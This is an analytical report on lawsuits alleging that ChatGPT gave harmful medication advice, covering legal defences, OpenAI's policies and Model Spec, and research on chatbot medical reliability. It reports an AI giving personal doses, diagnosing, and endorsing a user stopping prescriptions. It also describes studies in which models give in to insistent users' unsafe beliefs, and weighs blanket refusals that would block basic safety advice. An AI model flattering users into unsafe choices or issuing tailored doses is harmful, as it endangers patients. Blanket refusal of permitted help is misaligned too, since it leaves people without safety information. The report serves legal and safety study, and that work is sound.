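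Like a publisher, OpenAI serves a vast public and knows almost nothing about any one reader, but each ChatGPT answer responds to one person's account of himself, as advice in a consultation does. Under White's test, that personal tailoring should matter more than the resemblance to a publisher, at least for an instruction about a particular man's dose. OpenAI's best reply is that White was describing a relationship between people, in which the adviser knowingly takes responsibility for the client.

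#### *Chiles v. Salazar*

The Supreme Court made professional advice harder to regulate in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, challenged a state ban on conversion therapy for minors, which is treatment intended to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. She only talked with her clients. The Court ruled that the ban, as applied to her, restricted speech based on viewpoint, because it let her support a client's identity but not help the client try to change it. It sent the case back to the lower courts for stricter review.

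OpenAI can use *Chiles* to argue that advice does not lose its protection merely because a state calls it treatment. If section 2052 forbids ChatGPT to recommend a drug, it restricts speech, and a court must at least ask whether the state has a good enough reason. But section 2052 requires a licence from anyone who diagnoses or prescribes, whatever they recommend, so it doesn't favour one opinion over another. *Chiles* also concerned a rule that stopped a professional from speaking, while Rosenthal wants compensation for an injury, which is closer to an ordinary malpractice claim.

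Lower courts have already considered licensing rules that apply to pure advice. In *Hines v. Pardue* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with a retired Texas vet who emailed advice to pet owners without examining their animals. In *Upsolve v. James* (2025), another appeals court considered the case of New York volunteers who wanted to give free legal advice without being lawyers. It held that the licensing law restricted their speech but was subject to only moderate scrutiny, because it did not single out any message. Courts seem most likely to apply that standard to section 2052. California would then have to show that its rule serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary, and protecting patients from dangerous prescriptions is clearly an important interest.

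The First Amendment is a weaker defence against a negligence claim over how OpenAI trained and tested ChatGPT than against the licensing argument, although Rosenthal would still be seeking damages for what ChatGPT wrote.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, lets websites host other people's posts without being liable for them as a publisher would be. It covers only information "provided by another information content provider", and defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A platform is protected if a stranger posts bad medical advice on it, but not if its own staff write the advice.

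OpenAI would have to show that somebody else provided ChatGPT's answers. It could argue that the model learned from other people's text and responded to the user's prompt. The plaintiff's reply, that ChatGPT composed new sentences, is probably right. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content goes beyond what Section 230 protects, though his remark was not a ruling. The defence would be more plausible if ChatGPT had searched the web and copied a passage from a health forum.

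Social media companies have a better claim to Section 230, since their users write most of the content, but they have still been losing in California. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a state judge rejected the defence and sent three cases over young users' mental health to trial. A jury found Meta and YouTube liable in one such case in March 2026, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reports that in February another judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's suit against TikTok under Section 230. The plaintiffs in these cases blamed the platforms' design instead of any particular post. Rosenthal could also blame ChatGPT's design, but he may not need to, because its answers are much harder to attribute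 to a third party.

### The argument about access to care

OpenAI's broadest argument is that ChatGPT gives useful health answers to people who cannot easily see a doctor. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* cites OpenAI data showing that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users ask about healthcare each week, and that 5% do so every day. That 5% is 40 million people, the figure Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) takes from a report OpenAI published in January 2026. OpenAI also said in that report that about seven in ten health conversations took place outside normal clinic hours.

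These figures come from the company and measure how much people use ChatGPT for health questions, not how much it helps them. Still, many Americans have no regular doctor or put off appointments because of the cost, and a sound answer when clinics are closed can send someone to hospital in time.

This argument fits Rosenthal poorly, because he had a doctor he could have called. His lawyers can also argue that making a company pay for dangerous advice does not forbid it from giving good advice. Telephone nurse lines also reach people at night, and their nurses need licences and can be sued for negligence.

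The access argument can affect several decisions, though it is not a complete legal defence. When a California judge decides whether a defendant owed a duty of care in a new kind of case, the judge considers, among other factors, how imposing the duty would affect the community (*Rowland v. Christian*, 1968). Jurors can count wide access as a benefit when they weigh a design's risks. A judge who found against OpenAI might also order better warnings instead of blanket refusals.

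### Which defences could end the case early

A demurrer suits defences that raise only a question of law, because the judge has to accept the alleged facts. Defences that depend on evidence have to wait for a trial or for summary judgment, which a judge can grant before trial if no important fact is in real dispute and the law requires one side to win.

| Defence | Could it succeed on a demurrer? | What it depends on |
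|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT gave only general information | Unlikely | The wording of the chats, since Rosenthal alleges dosing instructions |
| OpenAI owed no duty of care | Yes | A legal judgement about foreseeability and public policy |
| The terms cap liability | Unlikely | Whether he accepted them, and whether OpenAI broke a statute or was grossly negligent |
| Rosenthal misused ChatGPT | Unlikely | What OpenAI could have foreseen |
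| Rosenthal was at fault | No | The jury's division of blame |
| The First Amendment | Possibly, at least against the licensing argument | Whether the answers are speech, and how personal they were |
| Section 230 | In theory | Who created the answers |

OpenAI would ask the judge early in the case to enforce the arbitration clause, because it would risk losing the right to arbitrate if it spent months litigating first.

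California also lets defendants file an early motion, called an anti-SLAPP motion, against suits that target speech on public issues. It would pause the exchange of evidence and make Rosenthal show that his claims had at least minimal merit. But in *FilmOn v. DoubleVerify* (2019), the state's Supreme Court denied this protection to confidential reports that a company had written for paying clients, because the reports contributed nothing to public debate. A private conversation about one man's medication looks even less like public debate, so the motion would probably fail.

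## What OpenAI's rules on medical advice required and what its safeguards did

OpenAI had two sets of published rules on medical advice in 2025. Its usage policies apply to customers, who can lose their accounts for breaking them, and its Model Spec describes how OpenAI trains its models to behave. OpenAI can cite the usage policies to argue that Rosenthal misused ChatGPT, and he can cite the Model Spec to argue that ChatGPT fell short of the company's own standard.

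### The usage policies before and after October 2025

In 2023 OpenAI warned customers that its models were "not fine-tuned to provide medical information" and told them never to use the models to diagnose or treat serious conditions. It dropped that passage in January 2024. In the version of its policy dated 29 January 2025, OpenAI told users not to "perform or facilitate" activities that could seriously affect safety, including giving tailored medical advice without review by a qualified professional, CTV News reported.

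That rule applied mainly to people who built apps or custom chatbots for others. A clinic could not let ChatGPT advise its patients without supervision, but someone who asked about their own prescription did not break the rule. Tech Justice Law, which represents Scott Winters, also reads the old rule as a ban on advising other people.

OpenAI then merged its policies into one list for all its products, effective 29 October 2025. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The new text was public before it took effect, since it appears in a copy saved on 3 October. A copy saved on 7 November has the same rule.

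Many users concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. OpenAI told CTV News that this was "not a new change to our terms". Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI work, said ChatGPT could still help people understand medical topics, The Decoder reported.

Winters's lawyers call the revision a fundamental shift and say it barred users from *receiving* personal medical advice. That reading is strained, because "provision" means giving. But the wording was loose enough for OpenAI to use it against a patient, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes it as a way to shift responsibility to users. That argument would be awkward for OpenAI, given how many health questions it knows ChatGPT answers.

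The latest revision of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), posted on 21 October and effective from 20 November, makes the argument harder still. It prohibits "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" without a licensed professional, which plainly does not cover a patient asking for himself. OpenAI also now forbids customers from implying that an AI holds professional credentials, much as AB 489 does.

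The October 2026 changelog does not mention the new wording on advice. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Usage Policies* (2026), an entry in a log of policy changes, still recorded no substantive change as of 29 July. The revision appeared within days of the first reports of Rosenthal's suit, but there is no evidence that the suit prompted it.

### What the Model Spec told ChatGPT to do

The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from developers (businesses that build on the models) and then those from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and the context of a conversation can override them. Only an instruction from the same level or a higher one can override a default rule.

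Under OpenAI's rules, the model should answer medical, legal and financial questions "without providing definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional", and should add a short disclaimer or suggest professional help. In OpenAI's example, a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. A good answer explains the likely causes and when to see a doctor, while "You have orthostatic hypotension" violates the rule. Winters also reported dizziness, and he alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia. If his quotations are accurate, ChatGPT did almost exactly what OpenAI had given as an example of a wrong answer.

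A separate rule covers conversations about mental health. The model should be supportive, but should avoid "unrealistic reassurances", diagnoses and recommendations of specific medication.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Can a user override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policies: no tailored licensed advice without a professional | Customers | No |
| Model Spec: information, not regulated advice | The model | No, because it is a developer-level default |
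| Model Spec: no diagnosis or specific medication in mental health conversations | The model | Yes, by explicit instruction |
| Model Spec: prevent imminent real-world harm | The model | No, because it is a root rule |
| Model Spec: do not encourage self-harm, delusions or mania | The model | No, because it is a root rule |

The suit over Bowen Wan's death reportedly objects that a user could override OpenAI's limits on medical advice. Under the October 2025 text, users could override the mental health rule but apparently not the general rule on regulated advice. Her parents could cite one passage, in which OpenAI writes that the Model Spec treats user and developer messages "interchangeably" unless both are present. An ordinary ChatGPT conversation may contain no separate developer message. But the ranking of authority is clearer and probably prevails. Her parents may also be relying on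 a later version, since Law360 reported that she died in 2026.

The Model Spec states OpenAI's aims, and OpenAI admits in it that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Departing from it would not by itself make OpenAI liable, but California courts let jurors consider a defendant's breach of its own safety rules as evidence of carelessness. Sam Nelson's parents make a similar argument, alleging that ChatGPT's advice to him "ran contrary to OpenAI's own safety metrics", according to Bloomberg Law.

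### Which rules applied when

The rules and the default model both changed during 2025, so the dates of Rosenthal's chats matter.

| Period in 2025 | Usage policies | Model Spec | Default model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 11 February | January 2024 version, revised 29 January | May 2024 version | GPT-4o |
| 12 February to 6 August | January 2025 version | February version, revised in April | GPT-4o |
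| 7 August to 28 October | January 2025 version | April version, revised in September and on 27 October | GPT-5 |
| 29 October to 31 December | October 2025 version | October version, revised in December | GPT-5 and its successors |

If Rosenthal began using ChatGPT in June, as Samanyolu Haber reported, the older usage policy applied to him for almost five months. OpenAI could rely on the newer policy only for conversations from 29 October.

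The two Model Spec rules closest to his allegations were in place all that time. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists both in the February version, at the same levels of authority as in October. In that list, the root-level rule mentions only self-harm. OpenAI had added delusions and mania to the rule by the 27 October version, which may have been too late to apply to Rosenthal's case.

### How the three alleged acts fare under the rules

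Under the Model Spec, whether ChatGPT could help Rosenthal choose a medication depended on how it worded its answer. It could compare several drugs and suggest that he discuss them with his doctor, but it could not tell him which one to take, even if he asked, because that would be definitive advice. The mental health rule, which bars the model from recommending any specific medication, is stricter as written but weak in practice, because a user arguably overrides it by asking outright which antidepressant to take.

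A personal dosing instruction is the clearest breach of the three, because the Model Spec leaves such decisions to a professional. If a wrong dose could have hurt him at once, the instruction would also break the root rule against advice that could cause "immediate physical harm". OpenAI can hardly deny that it considered this risk, because the Model Spec lists "incorrect medication dosages" as an error its models might make.

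Section 2052 covers reassuring him about disregarding his prescriptions less well than the other acts, but the Model Spec addresses it fairly directly. Its mental health rule warns against unrealistic reassurance and "normalizing harmful behavior", and OpenAI had also told its models since February 2025 not to be sycophantic. Neither rule forbids ChatGPT to sympathise with a man who dislikes his medication.

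Rosenthal did not clearly violate the usage policies. Before 29 October he was not advising anyone else, and after that date OpenAI would have to rely on the strained reading of "provision" to claim a violation.

### Training on health questions and HealthBench

OpenAI relies mostly on training to make ChatGPT follow these rules, and doctors write or assess some of the sample answers. With GPT-5, it moved away from outright refusals and trained the model to give whatever part of an answer it considered safe.

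ChatGPT also has automated filters. Winters's lawyers say these filters score every message for risk and could have stopped his conversations, but never did. OpenAI's public version of this technology has categories such as self-harm, violence and illicit activity, but none for medical advice, so it might not flag a calm question about stopping a mood stabiliser. ChatGPT's own filters may differ.

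In May 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations, many of them written with the help of an AI model. The company worked with 262 physicians, who had practised in 60 countries and wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the answers, each worth from −10 to 10 points. Another model, GPT-4.1, checks each answer against the criteria for that conversation. The score is the total points earned, including deductions, divided by the maximum possible.

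Here is an invented example, for a user who says he is stopping a prescribed drug:

- Warns that stopping suddenly can be dangerous: 10 points
- Tells him to contact the prescriber: 7 points
- Asks which drug it is: 5 points
- Endorses the decision without knowing the drug: minus 8 points

An answer that includes the warning and a question about the drug, but doesn't mention the prescriber, scores 15 of 22 points, or 68%. One that includes a question about the drug and endorses the decision scores minus 3 points, or about minus 14%.

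GPT-4o scored 32% on HealthBench, and o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, scored 60%. These scores are useful evidence for a plaintiff because OpenAI knew, a month before Rosenthal reportedly began using ChatGPT, that its default model did much worse on health questions than another model it already sold. The company can reply that o3 was slower and cost more to run, and that a low score may reflect incomplete answers more than dangerous ones.

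In August 2025, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode scored about 67%, and 46% on a harder subset. Winters's lawyers probably mean this result when they write that a newer model "didn't clear a 70% success rate" that month. If so, "success rate" is the wrong term, because the figure is a share of points and doesn't mean a third of the answers failed.

An average can also hide the worst answers. When OpenAI sampled 16 answers to each question and counted only the worst one, scores fell by about a third even for its best models. HealthBench conversations also average fewer than three messages, so the test could not show how ChatGPT would respond to someone who used it as heavily as Wan did.

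### The October 2025 changes for users in distress

OpenAI made several changes for distressed users in the second half of 2025. In August it added reminders to take a break during long sessions. In September it began sending some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which it said followed safety rules more consistently. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 mental health experts.

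OpenAI published its results on 27 October and estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. About 0.15%, or 1.2 million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure. The figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because any group of 800 million people includes many with these conditions.

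They do make it hard for OpenAI to call a user in psychiatric trouble unforeseeable, as do its test results. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, OpenAI rated 92% of the updated model's answers as acceptable, against 27% for the August version of GPT-5. Because the cases were chosen to be hard, this doesn't mean that the August model failed 73% of distressed users. But if Rosenthal was using GPT-5 in August or September and showed signs of mania, he was using a model that did badly on OpenAI's own test of such conversations.

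The October improvements all depend on ChatGPT recognising distress. A man who calmly says he has decided to stop taking his mood stabiliser may show no distress, even though stopping could put him in hospital weeks later. The rule on regulated advice matters more for him than any of these improvements.

### The retirement of GPT-4o and the models that followed

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers within days because many of them missed it. Rosenthal could therefore have kept using GPT-4o after August if he had a subscription. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Futurism's *Not a Doctor* notes that lawsuits over the model were already increasing in number.

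OpenAI says its newer models are better at recognising when a user needs medical attention, according to Quartz. The HealthBench and distress results partly support this, although OpenAI designed and ran those tests itself. The tests do not separately measure the behaviour Rosenthal complains of, and there seems to be no published figure for how often a current OpenAI model approves of someone stopping a prescribed drug.

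### How OpenAI promoted ChatGPT for health

OpenAI told users in its rules not to rely on ChatGPT for medical advice, but at the same time it was promoting ChatGPT for health questions. Winters's complaint quotes a company statement from August 2024 that models like GPT-4o "can widen access to health-related information". At the GPT-5 launch, Altman brought a cancer patient on stage to describe how ChatGPT had helped her understand her diagnosis and treatment choices. OpenAI called GPT-5 its best model yet for health and added that the model did not replace a medical professional.

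A company can offer health information and disclaim medical care without contradicting itself. But the promotion makes it harder to treat a medication question as misuse, at least from August 2025. It also makes ChatGPT somewhat more like the bankruptcy program in *In re Reynoso*, whose seller had advertised its expertise.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, Fox News reported. The service is a separate space within ChatGPT, with its own memory. Users can connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health, then ask about test results, prepare for appointments or get advice on diet and exercise. OpenAI said that it would not use these conversations to train its main models, and that more than 260 physicians had helped to develop the service. It says ChatGPT Health is meant to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat.

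Critics objected to ChatGPT Health within days of its launch. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, attacked OpenAI for asking people for sensitive information while it faced lawsuits over deaths. In Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on the Introduction of ChatGPT Health* (2026), a staff attorney called the launch a "strategic business move" by a company struggling with its costs. Both groups had little experience of the service to draw on, and outside tests came later.

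ChatGPT Health could help with one problem in Rosenthal's case. If a patient connected his medical records, they would list his prescriptions even if he forgot or chose not to mention them, so ChatGPT could detect that he was about to stop taking one. But the records would also make ChatGPT's answers more personal, and therefore harder to defend as general information.

### The orders that plaintiffs want

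Rosenthal's demands are unknown, but Nelson's parents and Winters both want ChatGPT Health suspended until independent reviewers find it safe. Its users could still ask ordinary ChatGPT the same questions, but without the link to their records, some might get worse answers. Winters asks for a pause on all OpenAI's "healthcare-related products", which a judge might read as covering more than ChatGPT Health. The length of a pause would depend on the reviewers' standard, and there is no accepted safety standard for consumer health chatbots yet. A short review with a fixed test would disrupt users much less than an open-ended one.

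The blanket refusals on diagnosis and treatment that Winters wants would be worst for users, since they could block even basic safety advice. Nelson's parents want narrower refusals, covering only questions about illicit drugs, but someone who has already taken two substances may urgently need to know that the combination can stop their breathing.

Both suits ask that ChatGPT automatically end conversations in a medical emergency. Ending the conversation might push some people to call for help, but it would leave others alone during the emergency. It would also conflict with the Model Spec, in which OpenAI tells its models never to quit a conversation about mental health. ChatGPT could instead give an emergency number, stop offering treatment advice and stay available.

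Destroying GPT-4o would have almost no effect on ChatGPT's users now. But Winters also wants OpenAI to delete all training data from consumers' use of the model, along with anything derived from that data. If OpenAI trained later models partly on those conversations, the order could affect products people use every day. There is some precedent for a narrower order. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

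His remaining demands would burden users less. He wants OpenAI to disclose its sources of training data and keep records that outsiders can audit, which would barely inconvenience users but would do little to prevent a bad dosing answer. He also wants warnings that ChatGPT can foster dependency and give dangerous medical advice. EMARKETER recommends keeping disclaimers visible throughout health conversations. These would take up little screen space, though many users would probably stop noticing a permanent banner.

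## How reliable chatbot advice about medication is

Several of the disputed points depend partly on how often ChatGPT gives bad advice about drugs. Jurors who weigh a design's risks against its benefits must estimate how likely the harm was, and OpenAI's argument about access to care relies on most of the answers being sound. The best-known studies test whether a chatbot or its user can name an illness and judge how urgent it is, which is slightly different from testing advice about drugs. Research on chatbot advice about psychiatric drugs, and on how models respond to users who insist, is closer to what Rosenthal alleges.

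### Why people using chatbots do worse than the chatbots alone

Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant played a patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, one of two other language models, or a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a web search or their own knowledge.

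When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using those models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. On this evidence, GPT-4o had far more medical knowledge than an ordinary person but was no more useful to them than a search engine.

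The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out something the model needed, and only seven of those users supplied more later. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% of its conversations, but many users left it out of their final answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, only a third of them correct, and users were poor at picking the right ones. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

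Missing information is at least as serious a problem for medication, since a patient may not think to mention a second drug. But the participants were role-playing, none of the tasks involved managing a prescription, and no one used the chatbot over a period of months. The study did test GPT-4o, which Rosenthal may have used, so in that respect it is closer to his case than most later research.

### The claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of emergencies

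*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health service, ChatGPT Health, in January, within days of its launch. The study used 60 case descriptions, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down or exaggerated the problem. ChatGPT Health had to assign each case to one of four levels of urgency, and three doctors had set the correct levels in advance.

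In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. All 64 answers were responses to four case descriptions of either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 answers. It also told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor.

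The 52% figure therefore covers only two illnesses, and mostly one of them. Scott Winters's lawyers use it more broadly. According to FindLaw, his complaint cites research as finding that ChatGPT Health missed high-risk emergencies in over 50% of acute cases. Winters had his embolism in July 2025, six months before ChatGPT Health existed.

OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). A spokesperson told Gizmodo that in real conversations both the user and the chatbot often ask follow-up questions, which can change the assessment.

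Independent researchers found some support for this objection. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same 60 descriptions through six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the four emergency descriptions, the error rate depended heavily on how the researchers posed the question and collected the answer:

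| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the exam-style instructions | A letter from A to D | 17% |
| Original, without those instructions | Ordinary prose | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Ordinary prose | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | A letter from A to D | 21% |

Every prose answer that counted as an error still told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and many added conditions, such as going to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high. A doctor who reviewed a sample did not agree that the asthma case clearly needed an emergency department. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models directly rather than the ChatGPT Health service, so their results don't show how often the service makes such errors. They also withdrew their earlier claim that natural conversation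 generally restores the models' performance.

The study by Bean and colleagues also weakens OpenAI's reply, because participants could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked and still did much worse than the models alone. A chatbot can fill in missing facts during a conversation, but the user can also steer its answers.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found a mild form of that steering. In borderline cases, adding a friend's or relative's opinion raised the share of changed answers from 3% to 13%, though nearly all the changed answers were still medically acceptable. The opinion made no significant difference in clear cases.

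The study's results on suicidal patients are more worrying. One invented patient, aged 27, said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line banner for all 16 versions of his message without laboratory results, but for none of the 16 that included normal ones. The laboratory results had no bearing on his risk, so the safeguard seems to have responded more to the form of the message than to the danger.

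### Choosing a psychiatric drug

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, November 2026) is the study closest to Rosenthal's allegation that ChatGPT helped him choose medications. The researchers gave 19 mental-health cases to 41 models from eight developers, including GPT-4.1 and a 2025 version of GPT-5 but not GPT-4o. They wrote each case three ways, as a clinician, a relative and the patient might describe it. In some questions they asked what the model would recommend in general, and in others they asked specifically about medication, therapy, procedures or apps. The models gave 35,055 answers.

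When asked about medication for binge-eating disorder, the models recommended lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant and the only drug US regulators have approved for the condition, in 79% of answers to patients and 91% of answers to clinicians. When patients asked an open-ended question instead of asking about drugs, the models still recommended it to 18% of them.

The models rarely gave patients a dose they hadn't asked for. Among answers that mentioned lisdexamfetamine, 70 of 240 to clinicians gave a dose for it, compared with only 4 of 265 to patients and relatives. The models also usually included the main cautions. Of 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine (a sedative that can cause dependence) for generalised anxiety, 539 warned about dependence, set a time limit or said that it was not a first choice. Of the answers to patients and relatives, 95% advised consulting a professional.

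These results favour OpenAI on ordinary first questions. If ChatGPT gave Rosenthal personal doses, it did something models rarely do when a patient simply asks what might help. But the researchers never asked what dose to take, which would invite a personal dose much more directly. Advice to consult a professional may also do little for a man who has already seen one and rejected the prescription.

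Psychiatrists often disagree about treatment, so the audit has no answer key. For 29 of the models, Flathers and colleagues compared each model's recommendations with its own ratings of the same treatments as a first choice. Depending on the model, 3% to 14% of the recommendations were treatments it had rated below neutral. Many of these were second-line options the model had recommended only on certain conditions, so the mismatches are weak evidence of bad advice.

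Misdiagnosis is a bigger concern. The models rated lisdexamfetamine as a poor choice for people with bipolar disorder, bulimia or anorexia, for whom it carries significant risks. Those ratings help only if the model identifies the illness. The audit used clear-cut cases, several of which named the diagnosis, but a real patient may describe loss of control over eating without knowing which disorder he has.

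### Doses, interactions and side effects

In 2023 pharmacists at Long Island University asked the free version of ChatGPT 39 questions from their own drug information service. They judged only ten of the answers satisfactory. ChatGPT wrongly reported no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and verapamil, a blood-pressure drug, although taking them together can lower blood pressure too far. Rosenthal reportedly also alleges that ChatGPT gave wrong information about interactions. But the free version in the study ran on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than any ChatGPT used by default in 2025, and the questions came from professionals.

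*Lived Experience Not Found* (Chandra et al., 2024) compared language models with experts on how to respond to people having bad reactions to psychiatric drugs, and concluded that the models struggled to match the experts. Side effects are a common reason people stop taking a drug, so a poor answer about them can lead users to decide to stop, even if they never ask whether they should.

Nearly half of patients with major psychiatric disorders do not take their medication fully as prescribed, according to research cited in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), a study of a specialised chatbot for questions about an antidepressant. This figure helps Rosenthal on foreseeability, because a company whose chatbot answers medication questions should expect to hear from many people who are thinking of stopping. It also shows how much good a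 chatbot could do by helping some of them keep taking a useful drug or discuss a change with their doctor.

### What models do when a user insists

A user who has already decided to depart from a prescription is likely to argue. Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, wrote 600 conversations in which a user holds an unsafe medical belief and presses the model to accept it over five messages. A third of the conversations concern medication and treatment, including risky changes to treatment. A doctor checked what the safe answer should be in every case. Across 20 models, the share of answers that agreed with the unsafe belief rose steeply:

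| Message | What the user does | Answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States the belief as a question or a claim | 5.9% |
| 2 | Cites his own experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Says that friends and family think the model is overcautious | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands agreement | 75.7% |

The dip at the third message is less encouraging than it looks, since many answers there became vague instead of safe.

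In one conversation, a user wanted to take two products that both contain acetaminophen (paracetamol), which can cause an overdose. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B answered the first three messages safely but then agreed with the user, despite instructions not to be sycophantic. Such instructions lowered the rate of unsafe agreement from about 58% to 44% across all the models.

GPT-5.4 Mini, another OpenAI model, was the most resistant and agreed in 21.9% of its answers, but it still gave at least one unsafe answer in half of its conversations. The models did somewhat better on medication than on symptoms that needed urgent care.

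The final rate of 75.7% probably overstates the danger to an ordinary ChatGPT user. Most of the 20 models are small or open-weight, and neither GPT-4o nor GPT-5 is among them. The user's messages in the test were fixed in advance, so a good answer could not persuade him, as it would some real people. Joy and Farhan also counted an answer as unsafe if it included sensible warnings but still supported the belief. The steep rise after the first message is more informative than the exact rates, because it shows that a model can give the right answer and then abandon it under mild pressure, which a test that asks each question only once would miss.

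In *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the pressure continued for ten exchanges. Nineteen models were given the relevant medical guidelines and each played an emergency doctor, while another model played a patient who wanted treatment he did not need. The doctors agreed to opioids for back pain in 27% of conversations, antibiotics for sinusitis in 38% and a scan for a headache in 44%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0%, for two of them, to 100%. Newer and larger models were not consistently more likely to refuse.

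The two perfect scores matter for a design claim because they suggest that a developer can build a model that resists a persistent patient. OpenAI could answer that resisting a request for opioids is simpler than dealing with a patient who wants to stop a drug, since that patient may have a good reason and the right to refuse treatment.

Neither experiment put human doctors under the same pressure, and doctors also prescribe unnecessary antibiotics to patients who insist. Both experiments also used scripted or simulated patients. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did better than real ones and that their results poorly predicted how real people did.

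### Evidence of benefit

Chatbots perform well in some comparisons with the alternatives. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini recommended hospital care for all five emergency cases. The British health service's online symptom checker recommended it for four, and a call with a nurse for the fifth, a sudden rise in pressure inside the eye. Both chatbots were too cautious about a kidney infection. Five emergencies are far too few to rank the tools, but the result does not suggest that people would be safer using an official website instead of ChatGPT.

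The clearest evidence that AI can reduce medication errors comes from a 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. They studied an assistant built on GPT-4o that checked clinicians' notes during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but the study did not show a clear difference in how patients fared.

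In Nairobi, a clinician examined the patient, chose what to record, and could ignore a bad suggestion. A person using ChatGPT alone has none of those protections. The study is good evidence that the model had useful medical knowledge, but it provides little evidence about how safe that knowledge was for patients to use without a clinician.

Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors using a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, while the model alone did better than either group.

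Doctors also make medication errors, so a court cannot fairly compare ChatGPT with a doctor who never does. A 2012 study for Britain's General Medical Council found prescribing or monitoring errors in about 5% of the prescription items it checked from general practices, and most of the errors were not severe. That rate isn't comparable with any of the chatbot figures, because researchers chose many of the chatbot cases to be difficult.

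The benefit is also larger for people with no doctor to call. Girish Nadkarni, senior author of the ChatGPT Health study, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that "the need for these tools is real" because access to care is limited. Because he supports the idea, his criticism of the product is harder to dismiss as hostility to AI.

### Retired models and newer ones

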